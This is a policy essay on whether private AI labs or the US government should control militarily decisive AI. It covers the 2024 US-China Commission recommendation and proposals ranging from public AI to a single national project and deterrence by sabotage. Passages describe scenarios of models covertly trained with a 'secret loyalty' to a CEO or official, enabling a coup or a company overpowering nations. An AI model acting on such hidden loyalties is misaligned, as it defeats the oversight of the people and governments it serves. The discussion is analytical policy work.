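# Private companies, the state and military AI: the legitimacy claim in US policy debate, 2024–2026

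## What the claim says and the forms it takes

A handful of American companies, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models in the world. Policy writers call these companies frontier developers, or labs. They own the models and largely decide when to release them. The US Department of Defense buys access to their models, and some of the companies have government contracts that restrict how the buyer may use them. The department has used the name Department of War since September 2025, though most people still call it the Pentagon. Since 2024 a growing number of officials, executives and commentators have objected that a private firm has no rightful authority over something that could decide wars, and that only a government answerable to voters has it. This objection, the legitimacy claim, is about who has the right to decide, and people who accept it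 disagree about whether a government would decide well.

### The argument in three steps

1. People whom voters can remove should make the decisions about military force.
2. Frontier AI is decisive military power, or soon will be.
3. So a private company should not control it.

Few participants in the debate reject step 1. An opinion piece in The Washington Times (2026) said that elected leaders and their appointees bear responsibility for the use of force, and added, "They answer to voters. Private contractors do not." The disagreement is over which part of the government step 1 refers to. President Trump wrote in February 2026 that such decisions belong to the commander-in-chief and the leaders he appoints, as Common Dreams reported. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued that Congress should set the rules for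 military AI. Step 1 is consistent with both positions, because voters can remove both presidents and legislators.

Step 2 is a forecast, and the argument depends mostly on it. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) described how a company might get there. The leading labs are now within a few months of one another. If AI systems take over the work of AI research, each month would bring far more progress, so a lead of a few months would become a very large gap in capability. The leader could then sell its system to the government, whose army and police would come to depend on it, perhaps without knowing that the company had trained it to obey the chief executive. Or the company could keep the system to itself and use it to design weapons that threaten the US military. In Senate testimony in September 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster,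 gave about a 50% chance that AI research would be automated by the end of 2028. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a less dramatic version, in which companies develop intelligence analysis and cyberweapons like those of states, but without the democratic checks.

None of this shows that today's models are decisive weapons. Cotra's scenario depends on how fast the feedback runs, and Kokotajlo offered his number as a personal guess. The comparison with the atomic bomb, on which this debate relies heavily, also has critics. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Rebecca Gibbons (2026) argued that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

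Leopold Aschenbrenner popularized the whole argument in June 2024 with "Situational Awareness", a 165-page essay that Axios (2024) found speculative but eye-opening. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to keep very capable AI under human control, and had since founded an investment firm. In the essay's fourth chapter, *The Project*, he predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the US government will be running some form of program to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people across all cognitive tasks) and then superintelligence, AI much smarter than any human. He wrote that superintelligence "should not be under the unilateral command of a random CEO". He argued that society has already decided that democratic governments control the military, and that superintelligence will at first be the most powerful weapon there is, so leaving it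 with private executives is the radical proposal. He called his main claim descriptive and expected something closer to the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing than to literal nationalization. Trent Kannegieter (2024), writing in Lawfare that August, replied that the essay's case for imminent AGI rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), people in Silicon Valley had discussed a government project for years, and the idea "hit the mainstream" with Aschenbrenner's essay. Later in 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a Manhattan Project-style program.

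Aschenbrenner trusts the state with this power because constitutions, courts, and generals who refuse illegal orders have a long record of restraining it. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warns that AI tools need very few people to operate them, so a government that has them may no longer need the cooperation of the officers who could refuse. If Amodei is right, the weapons in step 2 weaken the accountability that step 1 relies on. He still wants democracies armed with AI, within limits, and does not conclude that companies should hold the power instead. He counts AI companies among the risks and says the main thing they lack is "the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state".

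### What "control" can mean

In step 3, "control" can mean that a company owns a model, decides how a customer uses it, or decides who gets it and when. People who make the legitimacy claim usually mean one of these, and each leads to a different policy.

In the **ownership form**, the claim is that a company should not own or build such a system on its own account. Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argued that a weapon of mass destruction cannot stay in the hands of oligarchs. A Fox News opinion piece made the narrower argument that the government should own "core military algorithms" rather than lease or subscribe to them. The resulting policy is public ownership or command, at least of the military systems. This form depends on the strongest version of step 2. The government does not own Boeing, although Boeing's aircraft matter a great deal in war.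 By contrast, Aschenbrenner noted that private firms help make components for nuclear weapons but are never allowed to possess an assembled one. Public ownership is therefore justified only if frontier AI is more like a nuclear weapon than a military aircraft.

In the **use form**, a company may own and sell a model but may not decide how the armed forces use it. Breaking Defense (2026) quoted the Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell as saying in February 2026, "We will not let ANY company dictate the terms" of operational decisions. Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons maker Anduril, warned in Fortune (2026) of "corporate executives having de facto control over U.S. foreign policy." The matching policy is a contract term that permits "all lawful uses". This form hardly needs step 2, because the same principle would bar a caterer from choosing the army's missions. The Washington Times piece listed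 things the military has bought without giving the seller a veto, from radar and jet engines to food service.

The **release form** of the claim is that a company should not decide alone when to release a dangerous model, or to whom. *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* (Just Security, 2026) argues this about Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that could find and exploit hidden flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave access to selected operators of critical infrastructure. The article considers this choice reasonable but objects that it was left to Anthropic, because no regulator could have required it and the next company might choose differently. It proposes a public authority that can test a model before deployment and pause its release. Step 2 has to be read differently in this form, since the danger comes from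 anyone who gets hold of the model, including criminals, and the model does not have to be decisive on a battlefield.

### One contract, seen three ways

Suppose a company sells the Pentagon a model for intelligence analysis and planning. The contract forbids one use: nobody may let the model choose targets and fire on them without a person involved. (The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic in early 2026 turned on two usage restrictions, one of them of this kind.)

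Someone who holds the use form would strike the clause. On this view, Congress can ban autonomous weapons if the public does not want them, and a vendor should not do so by contract. The company can reasonably reply that the Pentagon read the clause and signed, and that a buyer who dislikes the terms can go elsewhere. That reply depends on how good the alternatives are. Once one model is far ahead of the others, its maker's contract terms start to work like laws, without having been passed by elected legislators.

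Striking the clause might not be enough, either. Rozenshtein distinguished restrictions in a contract from restrictions that a developer has trained into the model. Because of the trained restrictions, the model may still refuse the task. The government would then have to demand retraining, which looks much more like ordering a new product than changing the terms on an existing one, and which raises unsettled questions about free speech. The use form also hardly applies to a company that declines to sell to the military, because it covers only systems that the armed forces have bought. Luckey went further and argued that a defense company should also follow the government on whom it works with.

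The clause hardly matters to someone who holds the ownership form of the claim, because an unaccountable firm has the weapon with or without it. If the clause were deleted, the company would still have the weights (the trained numbers that make up the model), build the next version and be able to hold back its best system.

Someone who holds the release form of the claim would ask who judged the model safe to sell, who else has it, and whether anyone outside the company could have stopped the sale. That person could consistently want a regulator with the power to block releases and still think that this company may keep its clause.

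### Telling the claim from the arguments around it

Documents that call for government control seldom rely on the legitimacy claim alone. Most also use the race argument, that the government must act because China may otherwise develop advanced AI first. Many add that private companies cannot stop foreign spies from stealing model weights, or that companies under commercial pressure will cause a catastrophic accident. These are arguments about results, and a private company could in principle answer them by being fast, secure and careful enough. It could not answer the legitimacy claim that way, because voters would still be unable to remove its chief executive.

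A document's reason for government control is the legitimacy claim if it would still hold even if China had no AI program, nobody could steal the model, the model never malfunctioned, and the company's executives were decent people. The last condition is needed because fear of a tyrannical chief executive is a prediction about conduct, but it is easy to mistake for a view about who has the right to command.

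Aschenbrenner's chapter suits this test because he gives his reasons in separate sections. His argument about the chain of command passes, since he objects to betting on executives who turn out to be "benevolent dictators", and so objects even if they are benevolent. His warning that a chief executive could stage a coup does not pass, and neither do his sections on Chinese espionage, on labs that cut corners on safety, and on winning the race against authoritarian powers. Legitimacy is part of his case, but by his own account the case does not depend on it, since he wrote that, in some sense, "security alone is sufficient to necessitate the government project".

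The Fox News piece supports government ownership mainly by appealing to the race with China. It points out that China ties AI development directly to the state and that no executive in Beijing refuses the military access. Its only other support is the assertion that America "cannot subcontract the high ground", which could be a point about accountability or just about unreliable suppliers.

Keeping the two apart matters because they can conflict. Just Security blamed the lack of federal rules on the Trump administration's focus on beating China, so in that case concern about the race worked against public control. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2025) shows a similar split in its ranking of a private project, a national project and a US-led allied project on seven properties. It treats legitimacy, roughly whether people widely accept the process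 as fair and share in the benefits, as separate from security and safety. The private project ranks last on legitimacy, security and safety, but it ranks first on feasibility and above the national project on peacefulness and resistance to misuse. The rankings are one author's judgments, and Belfield says the field has no consensus. Still, they describe a coherent position in which handing AI to a single government makes it both more legitimate and more open to abuse.

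### Takeover, partnership and conditional control

What the government might do about any of this falls under three headings.

**Takeover** means that the government acquires ownership or operating command of a developer or its models. One instrument is eminent domain, the power to take private property for public use with compensation. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* (2026), jhallard, a former technical worker at a frontier developer, expects a sufficiently motivated government to use this power, or to rewrite the law if it falls short. The definition includes operating command because the government may take control without acquiring shares. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes a single AGI project under direct government control and notes that this would not require literal nationalization, though the practical result could be similar.

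**Partnership** means that the government funds developers or buys from them, usually through a procurement contract, while they remain private and free to refuse. Belfield's model is the F-35 fighter program, in which Lockheed Martin and its subcontractors do the work and the United States and its allies share the cost.

**Conditional control** leaves developers in private hands, but the government sets conditions on release or use and can punish refusal. One instrument is the supply chain risk designation, a formal finding that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems on security grounds. Its reach is disputed. Anthropic said in a February 2026 statement that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had implied that a designation would bar anyone who does business with the military from doing business with the company, and that he had no statutory authority for such a ban.

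The boundaries between these forms are blurry. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) places formal seizure at the outer edge of a continuum of government controls. The Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, alone covers much of that continuum. Rozenshtein explained that its best-established power puts the government at the front of the queue for a product the company already sells. Its broader and largely untested powers might let the president force a company to accept a contract, or allocate the company's services on conditions the president chooses, which is conditional control. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* suggests that the same law might even support a centralized project. *A DPA for the 21st Century*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, cautions against treating the act as a license to nationalize industry,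 since it contains many separate authorities, some of them narrow. In doubtful cases, it helps to ask whether the company can refuse without penalty and, if it cannot, whether the government has begun to run the company's work or only to limit it.

The ownership form points toward takeover, and the release form toward conditional control. The use form is compatible with partnership if the developer willingly accepts the "all lawful uses" term, but becomes conditional control if the government punishes it for refusing. A person can also accept all three steps and want a different arrangement. Cotra wrote that "Private companies should not have the power of nation states", but proposed two rules that leave ownership unchanged. Companies would have to offer for sale any model they use internally, and train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with a third party checking compliance.

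## The US-China Commission's 2024 call for a Manhattan Project-style program

On November 19, 2024, five months after Aschenbrenner published his essay, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), an official body, advised Congress to start a government program to acquire AGI. This was the first of 32 recommendations in the Commission's annual report. Citing China as the reason, the Commission called for a program like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. It asked Congress to pay private companies, not to take AGI out of private hands as the comparison might suggest.

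### Who sits on the Commission

Congress created the Commission in October 2000, around the time it was debating China's entry into the World Trade Organization. In the ChinaTalk interview *The China Commission's Report*, commissioner Michael Kuiken said that legislators approved closer trade but wanted someone to watch both China and the executive branch. The leaders of both parties in the House and Senate choose the Commission's twelve members. Senator Chuck Schumer appointed Kuiken, his former employee, who had worked in Congress for two decades. The Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, appointed Leland Miller, co-founder of the research firm China Beige Book. The commissioners hold about six hearings a year, and a professional staff does most of the research.

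The Commission cannot pass laws or fund programs, and Congress can ignore its advice. Miller described the commissioners' job as looking past the issues that occupy Washington today, which means that an idea may wait years for a bill. Kuiken credited the Commission with the idea behind the BIOSECURE Act, a bill aimed at Chinese biotechnology companies, and added that the bill had not yet passed. This is a commissioner's own estimate of the Commission's influence, but it gives a fair picture of how that influence works when it has any effect. All twelve members voted for the 2024 report and agreed that the AGI recommendation was one of its ten most important.

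### What the commissioners asked for

The USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) urged Congress to set up and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. It defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task".

First, Congress would give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority", and funding, for contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies and others. Agencies normally buy with money that Congress grants one year at a time. Multiyear authority lets them commit to purchases several years ahead, so suppliers can borrow and build with more confidence. The commissioners did not specify a sum, a lead agency or an owner for whatever the program produced.

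Second, the defense secretary would give a "DX rating" to items in what the commissioners called the artificial intelligence ecosystem. The rating belongs to the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, which implements the government's power under the Defense Production Act to have its orders filled first. Suppliers must fill orders rated DO before unrated commercial orders, and orders rated DX before both. Contractors pass the rating on to their own suppliers, so a rated order for a data center also speeds up delivery of the chips and transformers that go into it. The Pentagon reserves DX for a small number of programs of the highest national urgency, which have included the mine-resistant vehicles it rushed to Iraq in 2007.

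A DX rating changes the order in which suppliers deliver. It does not give the government shares in a supplier or the right to run one. The plan is mostly a partnership, but rated orders involve some compulsion because a company can refuse them only on limited grounds, such as not making the item.

### A reason about countries

The commissioners worried that China would catch up with the United States. USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the relevant chapter of the full report, argues that whichever country secures a lead in key technologies will "tip the balance of power in its favor", especially where the first to arrive gains a lasting advantage. The Decoder, a technology news site, quoted the commissioners' judgment that the two countries were "neck and neck" across emerging technologies, and reported that they put the United States ahead in AI models.

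On this reasoning, America would have won even if a private lab reached AGI first and kept the system for itself. If China had no AI program, this reason for the recommendation would disappear. The recommendation therefore rests on the race argument. In it, the commissioners did not make the legitimacy claim in any of its three forms. They did not object to companies owning AGI, restricting how the military uses it, or deciding when to release it. They probably did not make the claim elsewhere in the report either. Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist who went through all 793 pages on the day of publication, found only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in passages recommending the race.

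This is partly because Congress asks the Commission to report on the security implications of trade with China, and the rights of American companies against their own government are not an obvious part of that. The Commission also seems unlikely to have had a hidden preference for state ownership, since elsewhere in the report it criticized Xi Jinping for concentrating resources in state-owned enterprises, whose share of the market value of the top 100 listed Chinese companies had risen to 54% by June 2024.

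The best evidence for the opposite reading is the word "acquiring". In a government program, the government would presumably acquire the AGI, and perhaps it should be the only one to have it. But buying a capability does not by itself mean denying it to the seller. The Pentagon also acquires aircraft, and the companies that make them keep their factories. The commissioners gave no argument for denying AGI to the companies that build it.

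### What the Manhattan Project comparison added

Some news reports presented the government as the builder. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the panel wanted the US government to set up a modern Manhattan Project to develop AI beyond anything China had created, and recalled the secrecy of the original. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, highlighted the Pentagon's role. Lovely relayed a remark that it was telling that the Commission had not asked for an Apollo project, a reference to the civilian program that put people on the moon.

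These outlets mostly focused on the race and did not report that companies have no right to AGI. But the Manhattan Project comparison can suggest that conclusion, because if AGI is like the atomic bomb, it is a weapon, and hardly anyone thinks a company should have owned the bomb. Aschenbrenner had already made that argument in June. A reader who came to the Commission's report from his essay could easily take the recommendation as an official endorsement of his whole case, including the part about chief executives, although the Commission had endorsed only the part about China.

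The history of the Manhattan Project does not settle who should own AGI. The federal government owned the main plants, the plutonium and enriched uranium, and the finished weapons. The Army directed the work under General Leslie Groves, while companies and universities did most of the building and operating under contract. DuPont built and ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, a subsidiary of Eastman Kodak ran one uranium plant and a subsidiary of Union Carbide ran another. The University of California operated the Los Alamos laboratory, where scientists designed the bombs.

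Supporters of public ownership can therefore cite the government's ownership of the plants, while a company seeking a contract can cite DuPont's role. An exact copy of the arrangement would have the government own the data centers and the model weights while the staff of a company such as OpenAI trained the models. That goes well beyond what the Commission proposed. In 1942 no company made plutonium, so the government could pay for the first plants without taking over an industry. By 2024, however, the frontier developers already owned their models, and they and their cloud partners already had the computers. A program on the wartime pattern would have to duplicate, buy or seize these, and the commissioners did not say which.

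The Manhattan Project is a rather weak precedent for accountability to voters. The public did not know about it, and only a few members of Congress did. Harry Truman learned the details after he became president. Congress decided who should control atomic energy only after the war, when the race for the bomb was over. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a new civilian commission ownership of the country's fissile material and of nearly all the plants that could produce it. That law is a better nuclear precedent for the ownership form of the claim, because elected legislators debated it openly.

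### Was China racing?

Jacob Helberg was one of the commissioners and also an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, a software company that sells to the Pentagon. When the report came out, he told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Lovely looked for evidence of this in the report and its 344 endnotes and found none. The commissioners had shown that China's leaders want to lead the world in AI, but not that they are trying to build a system that outperforms people at everything. China's national AI plan of 2017 set a target of 1 trillion yuan for the size of its AI industry by 2030. Lovely thought this looked like ordinary industrial ambition, not a bid for a technology that would overturn the world economy. He compared the episode to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned of a Soviet lead in missiles that turned out not to exist.

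Lovely also found mistakes that someone who knew the field would have caught. The commissioners referred to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and in one place called OpenAI a model. These mistakes suggest a lack of care in preparing the report but have little bearing on whether its advice was sound. Lovely's complaint about the definition of AGI matters more. A system as good as people is a different target from one that surpasses the best of them at every task, so Congress could not have told from the text when the program had succeeded.

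Lovely claimed only that the Commission had not shown China was in a race, not that China was staying out of one. One reader objected that a 2017 plan reveals almost nothing about what Chinese leaders privately intended by late 2024, after several years of rapid progress, and that AGI would be just as important however badly a report described it. Lovely replied that the Commission's failure to produce evidence was itself informative. He seems right to put the burden of proof on the Commission, since it wanted a race. But the Commission receives classified briefings, so its members may have known more than they could publish. Helberg did not answer Lovely's request for comment.

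In March 2026 the Commission's own staff published a description of Chinese strategy that fits Lovely's reading better than Helberg's. In *Two Loops*, Luong (2026) wrote that China had organized its AI effort around open models and fast, wide adoption, on the theory that leadership comes from use and constant improvement rather than from "a single breakthrough model". Chinese documents use the term "general AI", but Luong explained that the emphasis is less on rivaling human cognition and more on goals such as manufacturing productivity. Factories that use cheap models produce data that nobody can collect from the internet, and that data then improves the models.

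Luong left open whether China prefers this approach or adopted it because US export controls keep it short of advanced chips. The paper also does not refute the race argument, since Luong found that Chinese labs had come close to the American frontier and described a contest that would shape the balance of power for decades. But if China's advantage comes from its factories, a crash program to reach AGI first would do little to counter it.

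### The 2025 and 2026 reports

The AGI program was not among the ten key recommendations in USCC's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025). The commissioners instead chose quantum computing as the grand national project, with a "Quantum First" goal for 2030, significant funding and a new institute for quantum software. Breaking Defense reported this under the headline *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025). The commissioners again argued that the first mover might gain an irreversible advantage. This time, though, they wrote that they were presuming, "for the purposes of this recommendation", that China was racing and probably hiding its most advanced work. This handles missing evidence more carefully than Helberg's statement to Reuters did, but a presumption is still a weak basis for a national program.

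The 2025 report's recommendations on AI dealt with chips. The commissioners wanted advanced chips to contain tracking technology to detect smuggling. They also wanted customers in countries of concern to rent the most powerful permitted chips through the cloud instead of buying them. But the second of the ten key recommendations, on advanced technology competition with China, is classified, so the AGI program could have survived there in some form. Four of the twelve commissioners, including Helberg, had been replaced since 2024.

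By 2026 the Commission's interest had moved to data and to Chinese models used in the United States. *US advisory body says China's data dominance gives it AI advantage* (Chen, 2026) reported the Commission's August warning that China was turning data into a strategic national asset. According to 观察者网's *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026), a Chinese account of the same Reuters story, Kuiken, by then the vice chair, called a national data strategy the Commission's most important recommendation. USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), released on November 18, has one chapter on data and another on China's effort to control every layer of AI technology, from chips to model weights.

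The summary of the 30 recommendations in Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) does not include an AGI program. The commissioners now wanted independent security reviews and time-limited permits before anyone could use Chinese open-weight models, whose weights are free to download, in critical infrastructure, national security work or work with sensitive personal data. They also wanted companies that export advanced AI chips to China to certify that the sales would not use up manufacturing capacity America needs. The permits would be a form of conditional control, since the government would decide who may use a model and for what. They would be required because the models are Chinese, and an American company's model would not need one.

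Congress does not appear to have acted on the 2024 recommendation, and no law has created the program. Even so, Axios (2025) described a broad appetite in both parties for outcompeting China in February 2025, when neither Congress nor the Trump administration intended to regulate AI much. In November 2025, President Trump created the Genesis Mission, a federal program that did adopt the Manhattan Project comparison, by executive order.

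## Proposals on who should build advanced AI, 2024–2025

The Commission called for AGI without saying who would own it. Between August 2024 and the end of 2025, several researchers and former officials addressed that question, some before the Commission reported and some in response to it. Their proposals range from government laboratories to a standoff that deters every country from building superintelligence. Only one of them relies heavily on the legitimacy claim.

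### A public option

*The National Security Case for Public AI* (Sitaraman and Pascal, 2024) made that proposal two months before the Commission's report. Ganesh Sitaraman is a law professor at Vanderbilt University, and Alex Pascal worked at the White House for seven years. They were responding to the common view in Washington that the United States should depend on a few leading companies to beat China and should avoid restraining those companies.

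Sitaraman and Pascal want the government to have its own AI alongside private industry. It would build data centers, train models there on public data, and hire its own staff for this instead of contracting the work out. Existing federal programs fall short of that. The Energy Department's FASST initiative, for which the president's budget requested $455 million, seemed likely to use some private infrastructure, and a contractor built and ran the Pentagon's shared AI platform. Sitaraman and Pascal would also regulate the private companies like utilities. The law once barred railroads from owning the coal companies whose goods they carried, and it could similarly separate cloud providers from model developers. Chip makers, cloud providers and developers would have to serve all customers on equal terms.

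The government would therefore own some models and decide how to use them, while companies kept theirs. The case for this starts from the risk that the armed forces will depend on one or two firms, whose leaders could raise the price or withhold the product because they dislike a policy. Sitaraman and Pascal give the example of Elon Musk, who acknowledged in 2023 that he had withheld Starlink satellite internet service to thwart a Ukrainian attack. They ask whether one person should be able to undermine US policy in a major conflict "simply because they want to". This is the use form of the legitimacy claim, made more than a year before the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic. As they note, the argument doesn't depend on Musk having been wrong about the war.

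They also argue that if a model turns out to have alarming new abilities, public employees should be the first to encounter it, because the public can hold them to account. This looks like the ownership form, but the reasons they go on to give are safety reasons, because a sufficiently careful company could address all of them. They say that a classified facility would contain the model better, that companies feel commercial pressure to release things early, and that the government has decades of practice guarding nuclear weapons and disease samples.

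The most doubtful premise is that the government's models would be good enough to free it from its suppliers. Lockwood (2024), who worked in the AI infrastructure business, complained in *A critique of the call for public AI* that papers like this one often describe the industry as it was six months earlier. He also doubted that the government could hire and keep the necessary staff. Money is another problem. *America's Superintelligence Project* put the large cloud companies' expected infrastructure spending for 2025 at $300 billion, almost a fifth of the federal discretionary budget and more than 600 times the FASST request.

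Sitaraman and Pascal reply that public AI would supplement private investment, and that the government has managed such projects before, including the atomic bomb and the moon landings. They add that even a modest public option would make contractors charge less. This is a reasonable answer on cost but a weaker one on independence, because a commander whose supplier refuses a task needs a substitute that works about as well. An older government model might be good enough to summarize intelligence reports, but probably not to find flaws in an enemy's software before the enemy fixes them, so the supplier would keep its leverage over the tasks with the highest stakes.

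### Control without ownership

If matching the companies costs too much, the government could leave them in private hands and tell them what to do. In the August 2024 essay *Soft Nationalization*, Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis predicted that the government would do this. They stressed that they were forecasting and did not recommend any of the measures they described.

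Cheng and Katzke thought Aschenbrenner's government project was possible but not the most likely outcome. Microsoft, Google and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion at the time, and their AI labs were closely integrated with the rest of their business. Nvidia, which made most of the chips, was worth $3 trillion. Taking over these companies would be enormously expensive and lead to years of litigation, and American policymakers mostly believe that the country leads because of private competition. Cheng and Katzke expected officials to get what they wanted more easily by tightening control gradually as their national security concerns grew.

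The essay lists thirteen sets of measures, each running from mild to severe. Oversight could range from collecting data on how a lab's models are used to stationing government staff permanently in the lab, like the resident inspectors at nuclear plants. A lab might have to report its largest training runs or get permission for them, and in the extreme case they could be banned. The government could ask who a lab's customers are or make itself the sole distributor. The most severe management measure is the power to appoint directors and executives. The precedent is Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the mortgage companies that Washington rescued in 2008. Private investors kept their shares in both while a federal regulator took charge of running them, an arrangement that would amount to a takeover if applied to an AI lab.

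In Cheng and Katzke's account, companies would own the models, and the government would gain more and more say over military use. They think the government will act because it is determined to stay ahead of China militarily and regards any challenge to that lead as a threat, not because of any view about who has the right to decide.

Their weakest assumption is that officials will stop short of full nationalization. In the comments on *Soft Nationalization*, a reader called Akash objected that the essay treated AI as a normal technology. He thought that if the government became really alarmed about superintelligence, it would overcome the legal and economic obstacles and end up with full nationalization or something indistinguishable from it. The reply was that owning frontier AI differs from controlling it, and that the government probably cares about only some kinds of control, such as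 over cyberweapons and over what reaches China. It might get what it wanted with little say over commercial products. The reply added that politicians would need several years to become as worried as AI researchers, and would try many of the milder measures in the meantime.

Akash is probably right that market values would not stop a frightened government. But it would want control quickly, and buying out shareholders is slow. His objection therefore weakens the prediction that control will grow gradually more than it weakens the prediction that ownership will stay private.

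### One national project

*America's Superintelligence Project* goes much further. Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the firm Gladstone AI wrote it in April 2025 after a year of work and more than 100 interviews, including with special forces operators and lab researchers. They argue that American labs are so badly protected that China can probably steal whatever the labs invent, while US intelligence agencies are not allowed to spy on American companies. An advance at a private lab might therefore reach the Chinese military before it reached the Pentagon. They propose a secured national project, which the Energy Department would probably have to supervise because of its experience with supercomputers, infrastructure and nuclear security.

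Under the Harrises' proposal, the frontier labs would do the technical work. The Harrises did not want the department to run the project day to day. Most of the energy, defense and security specialists they asked, including some inside the government, thought it would do that badly. Investors would receive profits from any model the project could safely sell, and the government would pay for security, oversight and research on keeping AI under control. The proposal does not settle who would hold legal title to the models.

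Under the plan, project leaders would answer to elected representatives, as generals do. Major decisions might require approval from several people, and instructions to the most dangerous models would have to be validated, as nuclear launch orders are with codes and keys. Researchers could report problems directly to the overseers. The Harrises argue for the project mainly on grounds of security and the race with China, but they worry about unaccountable power in the state as well as in the labs. They wrote that a political appointee with a four-year term who oversaw the project might end up with more power than any leader in history, without anyone having intended it.

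Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson had already raised that worry as an objection to any such project in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They argued that competing labs restrain one another. Each has people who could recognize misconduct in a rival's system and a motive to expose it. Each also has to sell good models to outsiders or lose business, so the rest of the world keeps some power. Labs are also less closely tied to the government when there are many of them, if only because the president has limited time.

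A merger would remove these restraints. The single project could keep its best systems to itself and more easily hide a "secret loyalty", a model trained to covertly serve a particular person. That would make a coup more likely. Laws could replace some of the lost restraints, for example by letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models. Hadshar and Davidson doubted that such laws would last, because the people in charge could drop them once they had enough power. Companies can't drop competition in the same way, because one that stops competing loses to its rivals.

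They also found the usual arguments for merging inconclusive. Pooling computers might lengthen America's lead, but China might pool its own in response. One project is easier to guard than five, but spies would try harder to get into it. Because these effects were unclear, the concentration of power was the deciding factor, and they judged a single project "probably net bad". They called the work a rough research note and listed seven ways in which they could be wrong.

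People who favor a single project have several replies, including one about security. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* cites RAND, a research organization that does much of its work for the government, which found that stopping a determined state from stealing model weights may be impossible without government help. Hadshar and Davidson saw no reason the government couldn't help several labs at once, though they said security was outside their expertise.

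A better reply is that the competing companies may not be much of a check. The Harrises quote a former OpenAI researcher as saying that the board's function is "to pretend to oversee the company", though some current employees disagreed. And if automated research lets one lab pull far ahead, as in Cotra's scenario, the others can no longer restrain it. To address this, Hadshar and Davidson suggested making the leader sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, and sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power. But only a strong and honest government could enforce such rules on the most powerful company in the world. Hadshar and Davidson concede nearly as much when they write that good versions of both arrangements depend on the government doing its job well.

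The Harrises reply that an American project would probably have checks and public oversight, while one under the Chinese Communist Party would have none. That may be true, but Hadshar and Davidson were comparing an American project with several American companies, not with a Chinese one.

There is also evidence that a race would weaken oversight. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) reported on RAND exercises in which participants had to respond to the arrival of AGI. Those who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage wanted aggressive action that would have required bypassing the government's normal processes, which are a large part of what makes a government accountable. The Harrises likewise accept that checks take time to develop and slow the work down.

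Supporters of the legitimacy claim can still reply that five companies are no more answerable to voters than one. Hadshar and Davidson care less about who has the right to be in charge than about whether anyone could stop the people who are. In a democracy, elections normally provide both the right to govern and a way to remove those who do. If a single project made a coup easy, voters would have little power to enforce their right to remove the president.

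### A Manhattan Project as provocation

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rejected, on other grounds, a government-led rush to build superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running Scale AI, which supplied training data to AI labs and sold to the Pentagon.

"Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues against gathering the best US researchers and chips into one project, because such a plan assumes that China would not interfere. China would find out about the project, since a site that uses so much electricity is hard to hide. Its leaders would fear permanent American dominance if they expected the project to succeed, and a catastrophe if they expected the Americans to lose control of the system.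 In either case they would have reason to sabotage it by tampering with training runs, hacking the data center or its power supply, or, as a last resort, bombing it. The paper argues that the same threat could keep the peace, since each side would hold back from a bid for dominance knowing that the other could sabotage it. It calls this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

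This argument is about safety and the AI race. It includes no proposal to change who owns the labs, and it does not depend on whether a company may limit how the armed forces use its model.

Deterrence depends on sabotage staying both feasible and fairly mild. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers deterrence a promising strategy, but points out that if data centers became very hard to hack or sabotage, the only threat left would be a missile strike, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. It also doubts that deterrence could do more than slow AI down.

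The Harrises observed that a rival has as much reason to sabotage a private lab close to superintelligence as a government project. The risk of provoking rivals therefore counts against anyone racing to build superintelligence and gives little reason to prefer companies to the state. A declared national program does, however, signal intent more clearly than a company's product plans. Forethought made this narrower point, suggesting that centralization might prompt China to speed up, put more effort into stealing weights, or even blockade Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made.

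### Moonshots and partnerships

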